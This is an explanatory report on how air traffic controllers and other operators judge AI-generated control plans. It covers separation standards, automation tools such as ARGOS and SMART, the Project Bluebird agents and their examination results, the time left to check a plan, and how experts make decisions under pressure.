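# Human judgement of AI-generated plans in air traffic control and other time-critical control work

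## What controllers decide, and where AI plans enter their work

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Controllers watch aircraft on radar, speak to pilots by radio, and give instructions that pilots must follow. For decades, software has warned them of problems ahead. Newer software also computes solutions, so controllers must judge plans they did not devise, often within minutes. Operators of trains, power grids and air defences face the same decision, with different time limits. In this report, an operator is anyone who runs a live system from a control position.

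An AI plan is a proposed action, or sequence of actions, that software has computed. The software may use machine learning, hand-written rules or mathematical optimisation. An advisory is the smallest such plan, a single recommended action on the operator's screen.

### Sectors, clearances and separation

Control centres divide their airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team is responsible for each. Sectors range from a few cubic miles at the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* Controllers work by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions for a pilot, for example to climb to a certain level, turn onto a heading or fly straight to a distant point.

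Aircraft must stay at least a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. In en-route airspace, where airliners cruise between airports, this is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher. A conflict is a situation in which aircraft are predicted to breach this minimum unless someone acts.

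Controllers often cannot see a conflict when it begins. *Conflict Detection*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, describes two aircraft heading for the same crossing point. At equal speeds, the second would trail the first by 20 miles. But the second is 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute and is only 5 miles behind after 15 minutes. The gap keeps shrinking past the crossing point, so the closest approach falls below the minimum. The controller has to act, even though the spacing on the radar looks comfortable for most of those 15 minutes.

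Controllers must do more than keep aircraft the minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services, teaches trainees to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Controllers call this ensuring separation. If one aircraft wants to climb through the level of another, the controller can clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which keeps the pair safe even if the radio fails, the wind shifts or the pilot responds late. The controller can also turn the other aircraft to pass behind before allowing the climb. Clearing the climb straight away because the two will probably miss each other is poor controlling, even when they do miss. An assessor applying this standard graded two software agents unsatisfactory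 for safety in a simulator, although their aircraft never lost separation.

Controllers also have to meet agreements with neighbouring sectors, which set in advance the point and level at which each aircraft will pass from one sector to the other. If an aircraft arrives at the wrong level, the next controller has to deal with it. Controllers therefore rarely consider only whether two aircraft will miss each other. They also consider whether both will reach their exit levels, whether a turn would take one of them out of the sector, and how the turn would affect a third aircraft that arrives in six minutes. A plan can be good at keeping the two aircraft apart but bad in these other respects.

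### Who looks how far ahead

Many en-route sectors have two controllers. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances. The planning controller works further ahead, agreeing entry and exit conditions with neighbouring sectors and looking for problems before the aircraft arrive. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007), an early account of one conflict-detection tool, describes different displays for the two roles. The planner's display gave the time of a predicted conflict and the least distance expected between the aircraft, with a side view of the flights and of any other traffic that might limit the solution. The tactical controller's radar display highlighted the conflict. A time horizon defined the planner's area of interest, which extended beyond the sector because a conflict may involve aircraft that have not yet entered or may happen after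 they have left.

A traffic manager balances traffic across many sectors, hours ahead, so that no controller receives more aircraft than he or she can handle. At the command centre of the United States' Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traffic managers adjust flight schedules and trajectories to manage congestion. They do not separate individual aircraft. If a traffic manager's forecast is wrong, the usual result is delay or an overloaded sector, and controllers can still prevent a collision.

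Software supports each of these jobs, and the airborne backup behind them, at a different distance from the event:

| Layer | Typical look-ahead | Who acts | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-flow planning | Hours, sometimes days | Traffic manager | Forecasts of demand and weather, lately also suggested changes |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to about 20 minutes | Mainly the planning controller | Predicted conflicts between planned trajectories |
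| Tactical controller tool | Up to 5–8 minutes | Tactical controller | A check on whether a clearance leads to a conflict |
| Short-term conflict alert | 1–2 minutes | Tactical controller, at once | An alarm |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Under a minute | Pilots | An order to climb or descend |

The middle rows rely on different data, although they are easy to confuse. According to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, the short-term alert usually assumes that each aircraft will hold its present track. Longer predictions also need the flight plan and the clearances already given, since most aircraft will turn or change level within 20 minutes. The short-term alert is a safety net for when ordinary controlling has failed or is about to fail. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, puts the alert's warning time at up to two minutes and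 expects controllers to assess the situation immediately and act.

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, or 32 in two minutes. At that rate, they cover the whole separation minimum in less than 20 seconds. The margin can be even smaller near an airport. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported that warnings had been on the tower's screens for at least 20 seconds before the collision and that the controllers had tried to notify both aircraft.

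Looking further ahead gives controllers more time to check a plan, but makes the forecast behind it less accurate. Nobody knows exactly how fast a given aircraft will climb on a given day or how the wind will affect it, and small errors grow with every minute. By the time the forecast is reliable, there may be no time left to check the plan.

### Four stages at which automation can help

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation that engineers and psychologists still use. It separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so it makes little sense to ask how automated a control room is without specifying the stage.

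In a conflict between two aircraft, for example, gathering means receiving radar positions and flight plans. Analysis means projecting the two flights forward and finding that they will pass 4 miles apart in 12 minutes. Choosing means deciding to turn one aircraft or assign the other a lower level. Carrying out means getting the clearance to the pilot, who then flies it.

Machines already do much of the gathering. Engineers have tested a camera-based system called Aimee at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi Airport. It covers the airfield in all directions at once and flags apparent conflicts. Flagging conflicts is part of analysis, the second stage, which is where most air traffic control tools belong, including medium-term conflict detection and short-term conflict alert. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the medium-term tools take over some of the detecting and monitoring so that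 the controller has more attention left for resolving conflicts.

Some tools of this kind let the controller test an idea before speaking to the pilot. One of them, iFACTS, has been used at NATS's Swanwick centre since 2011 and projects trajectories up to 18 minutes ahead. When a controller considers a new level for an aircraft, the display shows which conflicts that level would create. This "what-if" function is still analysis, because the controller thought of the level. A "what-else" function tests alternatives that the controller has not asked about, which brings it closer to choosing. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* reports better situational awareness and greater separation margins from trials with both functions. The trials were simulations and a shadow-mode exercise, in which a tool runs alongside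 live traffic without affecting it.

Few tools automate the third stage, the decision, though some tactical controller tools can suggest a heading for one or both aircraft of a pair, according to SKYbrary. The fourth stage is more automated, since controllers can send many routine clearances as text over a data link instead of reading them out. Automation has grown mostly at the start and end of the chain.

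When an AI supplies the solution to a predicted conflict, it changes the kind of work the controller does. A controller who receives only the prediction has to devise a solution, and in doing so learns why it works and what it depends on. If the solution is supplied, the controller can learn this only by checking it.

### The position at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no existing system automates controllers' decision-making, and that current tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. The first claim holds up. The second is slightly too strong because some tactical tools can suggest a heading, though they suggest a turn for one pair of aircraft rather than a plan for a sector.

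They name ARGOS as the system that has come closest. It is a prototype under development at the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation of 42 European states. The centre handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-western Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes its controllers' present aids as limited to detecting conflicts. ARGOS would display the set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. In some conditions, such as night traffic, it would also carry them out without a controller.

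Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at Eurocontrol Maastricht UAC*, compares two routes to full automation, using self-driving cars as the model. On the first, engineers automate one function after another in all kinds of traffic and eventually reach a stage where software makes the decisions and people only monitor it. On the second, they fully automate a narrow setting and then widen it, to skip that stage. Maastricht chose the second route, with fully automated separation in simple traffic. The choice is reasonable, but it does not remove the need for human judgement. Maastricht still plans automated decision support for complex traffic, where a controller will have to decide whether a proposal is good.

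Hendrickx's list also includes requirements for the plan itself. It must keep aircraft free of conflicts, with a margin that grows as the forecast becomes less certain, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes. The software should also try a direct route to the exit point, climb aircraft early and bring them down late, keep them inside the sector, and produce stable solutions, presumably so that the proposal does not change while somebody is reading it. Carvell and colleagues describe the solution methods as heuristics, or coded rules of thumb. Hendrickx lists machine learning for estimating vertical rates and speeds, so it would contribute more to the forecast than to the choice of plan.

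ARGOS did not enter service later in 2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed on 22 June, sought a programmer for the project's controller display and asked for experience with large operational systems. That may be a sign of ambitions beyond a prototype. But on 23 July the agency signed a contract for another programmer, and the contract's title, *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026), still refers to the prototype.

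The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has also tried a "digital controller" with European controllers in validation exercises. It aims to let one person run a position that now needs two (DLR, *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*). EUROCONTROL's working group on automation focused on prototyping and on testing ideas in simulation before deployment at its Swanwick meeting, according to NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026).

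In 2026, AI recommendations entered daily service first among traffic managers, who work one level above controllers and have the most time to consider them. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that the FAA began using an AI planning system called SMART on 21 September to recommend changes to routes and schedules, and extended it to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November. The FAA's head told Congress that the agency was still validating SMART in December and kept it apart from the equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

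### Accepting, changing, refusing, and doing nothing

An operator who receives a plan can accept it, change it or refuse it. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues require any system that suggests a new route to a controller to allow all three. In their example, a reroute around turbulence, the controller may have more recent information than the software or see that the new route causes trouble elsewhere. Refusing the plan or replacing it with another is called an override.

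Changing a plan can be the most laborious option. If software has coordinated clearances for four aircraft and the controller alters one heading, the other three clearances may no longer work, and nobody has checked the new plan. A what-if function helps by projecting the effects of the change. Without one, the controller has to redo the projection mentally under time pressure.

Aircraft keep moving while a controller considers an advisory. Two airliners flying head-on close by 16 miles in a minute, and after that delay a conflict that a gentle turn would have solved may need a sharp one. If the controller doesn't respond at all, the result depends on how the software is designed. If it waits for approval, the existing clearances stay in force, which is harmless if they already ensure separation but otherwise lets the predicted conflict develop. If it acts unless somebody stops it, not responding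 has the same effect as approving the plan.

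## How an AI plan is made, and what it can leave out

Software that proposes clearances goes through much the same steps whatever method it uses. It collects data on the traffic, predicts where each aircraft will go, looks for conflicts, searches for clearances that would remove them, ranks the candidates and displays the top one. The controller usually sees only that clearance. If the wind data are wrong, or the ranking ignores something important, the proposal still looks as neat on the screen as a good one.

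### From radar data to a proposed clearance

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has described these steps in detail. Its researchers built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace that London's en-route centre controls. They use it to test agents, which are programs that issue clearances by themselves, so far only in simulation.

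Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, list what goes in. Radar and other sensors report each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed about every six seconds. Flight plans give the aircraft type, the route and the requested levels. NATS's own systems record the clearances that controllers have issued and the exit conditions they have agreed with their neighbours, and the Met Office supplies a forecast every three hours. (SMART, the FAA's tool for traffic managers, draws on over 200 data sources, its maker told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).)

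These data do not include several things that affect a flight, such as the aircraft's exact weight, the airline's operating habits and how soon the pilot will act on an instruction, so the program has to estimate them. Bluebird's simulator reproduces some of this uncertainty by giving agents a forecast wind but moving the aircraft with a separate "true" wind that the agents cannot see.

Prediction usually starts from a physical model of each aircraft type. The standard one, EUROCONTROL's BADA, calculates climbs and descents from thrust, drag and speed. Descents are the hardest part to predict because airlines and local procedures vary so much. Pepper and colleagues replayed a week of traffic from July 2019 and compared predicted with actual descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in London's airspace. BADA's average error in the rate of descent was 1,009 feet per minute. A version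 they corrected with local flight records had an average error of 566 feet per minute. They used wind data reconstructed after the flights, so a live system with only a forecast would probably do worse.

Finding conflicts is then mostly arithmetic. The program compares every pair of aircraft at every future moment and flags any pair that comes closer than the minimum separation. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, which a computer can easily check.

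Searching for a solution is much harder. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) counts the clearances a controller could give one aircraft. There are 72 headings in steps of 5 degrees, at least a dozen relative turns, plus all the levels, speeds and direct routes, which bring the total above 100 and perhaps close to 200. With 100 options each, two aircraft have 10,000 combinations and four have 100 million, even before considering when to issue each clearance. No program can try them all, and designs differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

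The output may be a complete path for every aircraft, a list of clearances with the moment to issue each, or a single advisory.

### What the ranking counts

Many planners rank candidates with an objective function, a formula that turns each plan into one number. A generic version for a plan *p* looks like this:

cost(*p*) = *w*₁ × extra distance + *w*₂ × extra fuel + *w*₃ × error in exit level + *w*₄ × number of clearances

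The designers choose the weights *w*. The program then looks for the plan with the lowest cost among those that satisfy a set of constraints:

- every pair of aircraft keeps the separation minimum throughout the forecast;
- every aircraft stays inside the sector until its agreed exit point;
- every aircraft is physically able to fly its clearances.

A constraint removes a plan from consideration altogether. A cost only counts against it, and a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh the cost.

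Suppose plan A adds 8 miles to a flight and plan B adds 5, with no other difference that the formula measures. Plan B also takes an aircraft close to the corner of the next sector, so the controller would have to phone a colleague there who is already very busy. The formula has no term for the phone call, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Plan B therefore scores 3 miles better however overwhelmed the colleague is, whereas even a tiny weight would begin to affect the comparison as the harm grew.

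Carvell, De Ath and colleagues in effect tested this using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator and the objective function takes the form of a reward. Their agents steered two aircraft along routes through a test sector for 30 simulated minutes. One version was rewarded for staying near the centre of the route and reaching the exit, with no penalty for frequent instructions. It issued an average of 113 instructions per run, turning the aircraft left and right to keep them near the centre. No controller would work like that, because it would overload pilots and fill the radio frequency. When the researchers added a penalty for any instruction within a minute of the last one, the average fell to 14.5. It fell to about 7 once they merged consecutive 10-degree turns into single larger ones.

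They then trained agents to also keep the two aircraft apart. Their formula treated safety as a weighted penalty rather than a constraint, so the program could trade it against other things. Under this formula, two aircraft 30 miles apart and on course to pass at exactly 5 miles incur a penalty of about 0.59 at each six-second step, slightly less than the 0.63 for an aircraft 6 miles off the centre of its route. The final bonuses, worth up to 35 points, depended on reaching the exit, staying within the airspace and giving few instructions, but not on separation.

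In 100 test runs, this agent let the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other once. A second agent, which chose among 37 actions instead of 5, did so nine times. The first agent also went back to giving more instructions, about 81 per run or 40 per aircraft, although its bonus required fewer than 30. The researchers were testing a training technique, not proposing the agent for operational use. Still, anyone judging a plan from such a system should ask whether separation was a constraint or just one factor among several.

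### Hawk, Falcon and Mallard

Project Bluebird's other agents find their plans in different ways. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers, discussions with instructors and training material. It works through a decision tree with two sets of rules. It uses the main set to deal with safety and resolve conflicts, then uses the other to try to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. If two aircraft need to swap levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that they are far enough apart sideways, then let one climb and the other descend.

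Controllers can recognise a solution that uses a standard manoeuvre because it resembles their own. Its weakness is that it assumes the manoeuvre will be safe whenever the geometry looks standard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Bluebird's rules-based agent, which simulates only a short way ahead. Resolving one conflict may create a worse one after the period the agent has checked.

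Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints, each with a level. It adjusts the waypoints and levels using CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. CMA-ES generates a batch of slightly different plans around its current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess towards the best scorers. It also tracks which changes tend to work well together, such as a later turn with an earlier climb, and uses that pattern to generate the next batch. Falcon doesn't need a list of standard manoeuvres, so it can find solutions that no instructor would have suggested.

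Because of that freedom, an optimised plan can meet every constraint and still look erratic or be awkward to express in ordinary radio phrases. Controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural, but Kent and colleagues consider such preferences extremely hard to write into a cost function.

Kent and colleagues' own agent, Mallard, combines rules with a long look ahead. They designed it for a future kind of airspace in which aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The outer lanes are 7 miles apart, and aircraft with the required navigation equipment stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in the outer lanes are at least 5 miles apart even if both drift inwards. Mallard chooses among lanes, levels and speeds, which leaves far fewer options than allowing any heading would.

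Every few seconds, Mallard starts from an efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour. It repeats the simulation with different winds, with slow pilots, and with a radio failure that stops all instructions for 15 minutes. If two aircraft come too close in any of these runs, the program classifies the earliest conflict by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their tracks, and which one is faster. Each class has a ranked list of remedies. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the list begins with moving both into side lanes, followed by a descent, a climb and an exchange of levels.

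Mallard inserts the first remedy into the two flight plans and simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy creates a new conflict, for instance with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that too. If it can't, it goes back and tries the next remedy on the list. It accepts the first plan in which every simulation is safe, even if a later plan would have been shorter. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

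In Kent and colleagues' algorithm, the search goes three conflicts deep and each conflict it resolves uses up one level, so a sector with four unrelated conflicts in the coming hour would trigger the fallback unless one manoeuvre happened to remove two of them. They can raise the limit, but the search would then take longer. Mallard can also use only the manoeuvres in its library, and it assumes that severe weather has not disrupted the lanes. Its designers have reported only walkthroughs, in which controllers found its reasoning broadly familiar, and early tests on a few exercises.

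Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are further from producing a usable plan. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them in the controller's role, using 36 exchanges from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. The models reproduced the form of controllers' speech but often got the content wrong, and their errors accumulated as the conversation went on. One model had fallen into replying "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot the next frequency. The study tested radio messages rather than solutions to conflicts, but it shows that correct phraseology is poor evidence of a correct instruction. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes a more cautious use in other research, where a conventional program generates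 the solutions and the language model only filters or ranks them according to preferences the controller has expressed in words.

### Testing software with a trainee's examination

New controllers at NATS begin with a five-month course. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an examination on exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for software through a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, and called the result Machine Basic Training. It is a better test than those in most air traffic research, because researchers often simplify the job to suit their chosen method.

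Each agent controlled three hidden 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched every run, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and made the final decision on whether the agent was satisfactory in each of four areas. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The examination has no fixed pass mark, and an assessor may forgive an isolated slip but fail a candidate for a pattern of similar ones.

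Grades like these depend on judgement, so the researchers checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64, but this adds little because an average correlation of 0.59 among seven raters already implies a W of about 0.65. Agreement was well above chance and no weaker for agents than for trainees, but it was far from perfect, so a single instructor's grade for a single run should carry limited weight.

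| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The January grades reflect the two designs. Falcon's developers had made the agreed exit levels a constraint, and Falcon got full marks for coordination. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling because it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly techniques the college teaches. Hawk's methods were more familiar, but some of its aircraft missed their exit levels, one by so much that it involved two other sectors. According to the project's own account, published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, the main trouble for one of the two agents was a lack of processing power rather than its logic.

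Hawk's developers used the assessors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level. The improvement is real, but the researchers describe only one set of three examination exercises. If they reused it in August, the developers had already read detailed criticism of Hawk's performance on the same problems. Pepper and colleagues call Hawk close to a passing grade. It has only one area left to pass, but that area is safety, which the course puts first.

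### Why keeping aircraft apart is not enough

Aircraft stayed separated in all of Falcon's exercises, but the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. Aircraft also stayed separated throughout Hawk's exercises, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The aircraft stayed apart because the flights went as predicted, and the clearances would not have protected them if the flights had gone differently.

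Suppose an aircraft at 36,000 feet has to descend to 30,000, and another is crossing its path at 33,000. The software predicts that the first will descend at 1,500 feet per minute and that the two will come within 5 miles of each other after four minutes. By then the first aircraft should be level at 30,000 feet, safely 3,000 feet below the other. But if it descends 566 feet per minute more slowly, which is the average error of Bluebird's improved model, it will be only about 740 feet below, and the pair will have lost separation. If the pilot also starts the descent a minute late, the two aircraft will be at almost the same height.

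A controller who ensures separation would clear the descent only to 34,000 feet until the two aircraft have passed. The descending aircraft then stays high for longer, burns a little more fuel and may have trouble reaching its exit level. An objective function that penalises these effects, and checks separation only on the predicted paths, will always score the direct descent higher.

A record of good results is therefore a weak guide for the controller who has to accept or refuse the plan. The direct descent works on most days, and each success makes the software look more reliable. Both versions show two paths on the screen that miss each other, so the controller has to ask where the aircraft would go if nobody gave another instruction. Explanations could help if they answered that question.

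Designers can build some of this into the software. Mallard simulates a radio failure and rejects any plan that depends on a further instruction within 15 minutes, which is close to the standard that NATS teaches. Even the reinforcement-learning agent's reward penalises a predicted close pass while the aircraft are still far apart. Its designers criticise an earlier system for penalising only actual losses of separation, because this permits decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

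### What the examination left out

Human trainees also have to show that they can communicate and cope with pressure and mistakes, but Carvell and colleagues left both areas out of the machine version. Agents sent their instructions as text from a fixed list, so nobody tested whether they could notice a pilot reading back a clearance incorrectly. The simulator also accepted several transmissions at once. Only one person can speak at a time on a real frequency, so a plan that needs five clearances within ten seconds would fail there even though it works in the simulator.

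The test also covered only part of coordination. The researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and the agents had to meet them. The agents did not have to phone the next sector to negotiate a different level, which is often how a controller gets out of a difficult position. The researchers could switch off the wind if an agent could not handle it. The test excluded aircraft without working transponders, and Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and intruding aircraft for later work.

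Trials with live traffic would test some of these things. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on the digital twin, lists a live shadow trial of one sector among the project's goals, and Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment that would feed an agent real-time data. A shadow trial can show what an agent would have done, but not how the traffic would have responded, because the aircraft follow the human controller's clearances.

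### Five ways a plan can fail

A bad plan can come from any of the steps that produced it, and the cause determines what evidence would expose it.

| Failure | Example | How a controller might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A controller gives a new level by voice but does not enter it, so the software predicts from the old one | The plan starts from a clearance that is no longer in force |
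| Wrong prediction | An aircraft descends much more slowly than the model expects | The aircraft falls behind the predicted path |
| Missing constraint | The plan needs more radio calls than one frequency can carry | The controller tries to schedule the calls and runs out of time |
| Wrong goal | The software saves distance at the expense of orderly traffic | The plan differs from what colleagues would do, with no clear benefit |
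| No margin for error | One aircraft descends through another's level on the strength of a forecast | The plan becomes unsafe if the next instruction never arrives |

These failures can combine. In the example of the descending aircraft, the prediction was wrong and the plan had no margin to absorb the error. A better forecast would make that accident less likely, but it would not help with a crowded radio frequency that the software does not model. More computing power would not help either, because it would only speed up the search for the best plan under the same incomplete formula.

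Checks inside the software have a similar limit. Mallard tests each plan in the same simulator it used to create the plan, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the data or the model would carry through to Mallard's decisions. If simulated aircraft descend too fast, both the plan and its safety check will be wrong, although varying the conditions catches some of these errors. A controller can compare the plan with evidence from outside the simulator, such as a pilot's report of turbulence or an aircraft that is visibly late starting its descent.

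## Checking a plan in the time available and weighing its consequences

A controller cannot spend all the time before a predicted conflict judging a plan. Some of it passes before the plan appears on the screen, and some must be left for the controller to give the clearance, the pilot to react, and the aircraft to move far enough out of the way.

### Working out the time for judgement

The time for judgement is what remains after these deductions:

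time for judgement = time until separation is lost − time the manoeuvre needs to work − time to transmit the clearance, read it back and react − time the plan took to arrive

Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same level, 60 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots. They close at 15 miles a minute, so the gap shrinks to the 5-mile separation minimum in 220 seconds.

The controller could turn one aircraft by 30 degrees. Because the speeds are equal, its direction of approach relative to the other aircraft shifts by half the turn, or 15 degrees. The two aircraft then miss each other by about 0.26 (the sine of 15 degrees) times their distance apart when the turn begins. For them to miss by 5 miles, the turn must begin while they are still at least 19.3 miles apart, and they reach that range after 163 seconds. If communication and response take 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the controller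 has to start speaking by 133 seconds.

A climb gives the controller slightly more time. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft gains 1,000 feet in 40 seconds, so it must start climbing by the 180-second mark and the controller must start speaking by the 150-second mark.

| | 30-degree turn | 1,000-foot climb |
|---|---|---|
| Separation lost after | 220 s | 220 s |
| Latest start of the manoeuvre | 163 s | 180 s |
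| Left for judgement if the plan arrives at once | 133 s | 150 s |
| Left if the plan arrives after 60 s | 73 s | 90 s |
| Left if the plan arrives after 120 s | 13 s | 30 s |

The deadline also depends on how sharp a turn the controller will accept. A 20-degree turn has to begin by 125 seconds, but a 60-degree turn, which takes the aircraft further off its route, can begin as late as 200 seconds.

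Real margins are smaller than in this example, which assumes still air, constant speeds, an instant turn and a miss of exactly 5 miles with nothing to spare. At 25 degrees of bank, an airliner at this speed takes about 27 seconds to turn through 30 degrees, which removes about 13 seconds from the 133. A heavy aircraft near its ceiling may climb at only 500 feet a minute, which leaves the controller 70 seconds instead of 150. The example also leaves out the rest of the sector. If two other flights need 20 seconds of attention each, the controller loses another 40 seconds.

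### How long pilots take to respond

Allowing 30 seconds for a pilot to react to a critical instruction is reasonable for planning, but some pilots will take longer. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, note that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has used this fixed figure in its collision-risk models. They also matched radio recordings from one of Maastricht's sectors with aircraft tracks. In one case, a controller told a Ryanair flight to turn right to avoid a Lufthansa flight. The pilot read the instruction back after 3 seconds, and the aircraft began to turn after 22. Another flight took about 20 seconds to leave its route and about 39 to start back towards it once the controller allowed it. These are single cases because a person still has to check each one by hand.

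*Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of records, about 830,000 clearances from Sweden. The average time between the clearance and the first sign of the manoeuvre was 20.5 seconds. The most common delay was about 11 seconds, but some lasted longer than a minute. The average excludes delays above 90 seconds, so it is of little use for judging the slowest responses. Pilots also took longer to respond at high altitude, where most en-route conflicts occur.

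The Swedish data do not show which clearances were urgent, and pilots probably react faster when told to turn at once. Wüstenbecker and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which pilots responded to an onboard system's suggestions in about 15 seconds for lower-priority conflicts and 8 seconds for higher-priority ones. But software cannot easily replace the allowance with a forecast for the particular pilot. The researchers' model, trained on altitude, speed, time of day and the size of the manoeuvre, explained at least 73% of the variation in how long manoeuvres took to complete, but only 24% of the variation in when pilots began a turn and 1% of the variation in when they began a level change.

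### Late plans and late alerts

Software can compute a plan quickly. In one simulated emergency landing, the system in *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) took about 4 seconds to plan a path, exchange messages with other aircraft and generate advisories for them. That delay would hardly matter in the head-on example. Plans are more likely to come late because the software detected the conflict late or the controller was busy when the plan appeared.

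If a tool first shows this conflict and its solution two minutes before separation is lost, the controller has 33 seconds to judge the turn or 50 seconds to judge the climb. If the tool first shows them one minute before, both deadlines have already passed, and only a sharper turn or an unusually quick response would still work.

Those 33 seconds can be compared with controllers' response times in simulator tests the FAA ran in the early 1990s, using a prototype that advised controllers on resolving conflicts. Krauth and colleagues report that controllers typically took 12 to 18 seconds between the alert and their spoken clearance, and the slowest 5% took nearly 30 seconds or more. Half a minute is therefore enough for most controllers to respond, but it leaves little time to check again or make another attempt.

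*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that situations in which people cannot oversee the software are "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. That may be true of today's tools, most of which leave the choice of solution to the controller. It would stop being true if a system often proposed plans only a minute before they were needed.

### How experienced people decide so quickly

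Gary Klein, an American research psychologist, developed the recognition-primed decision model after studying firefighters and other experts at work. He found that what they did under pressure did not fit well with the method textbooks on decision-making often recommend, which is to list the options, score each one against the same criteria and choose the best.

In this model, an expert recognises the situation as a familiar kind, which brings a typical response to mind. The expert then imagines carrying out that response in the current situation, and acts on it if it works, adjusts it if it nearly works, or tries the next response that comes to mind if it fails. The expert considers one option at a time and takes the first that is good enough, even if a better one exists. Researchers have described the same pattern in trauma nurses and chess players, and the pilots who ditched an airliner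 in the Hudson River in 2009 are a popular example.

A controller who sees the head-on pair might recognise "opposite direction, same level" and think of a climb. The controller imagines the climb, notices a third aircraft 1,000 feet above and switches to a descent. No aircraft is below, so the controller gives the clearance. This may take a few seconds, and the controller never compares a climb, a descent and six possible headings.

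Records of real clearances fit this account but don't prove it. About 76% of the clearances that Wüstenbecker and colleagues kept for analysis were changes of level, 14% were turns and 10% were changes of speed. The turns clustered at multiples of 10 degrees, and about a third of the speed changes were reductions of roughly 20 knots. This looks like a small stock of ready-made moves, but training and equipment would also produce round numbers, and most of these clearances probably had nothing to do with a conflict.

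The Maastricht recordings include an example of a controller thinking ahead. An Air France flight was due to turn at a point on its route, which would have brought it into conflict with an easyJet flight. About 90 seconds before the turn, the controller told the pilot to continue on the present heading. This resolved the conflict by cancelling a manoeuvre instead of adding one, and left the pilot plenty of time to respond.

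Klein's model also implies that experts can go wrong by mistaking an unusual situation for a familiar one, or by having too little experience of a situation to imagine correctly how a response would turn out. Both errors matter when controllers judge AI plans. Controllers can judge the standard manoeuvres that Hawk uses by recognition, but they have to work through an unfamiliar path from Falcon step by step.

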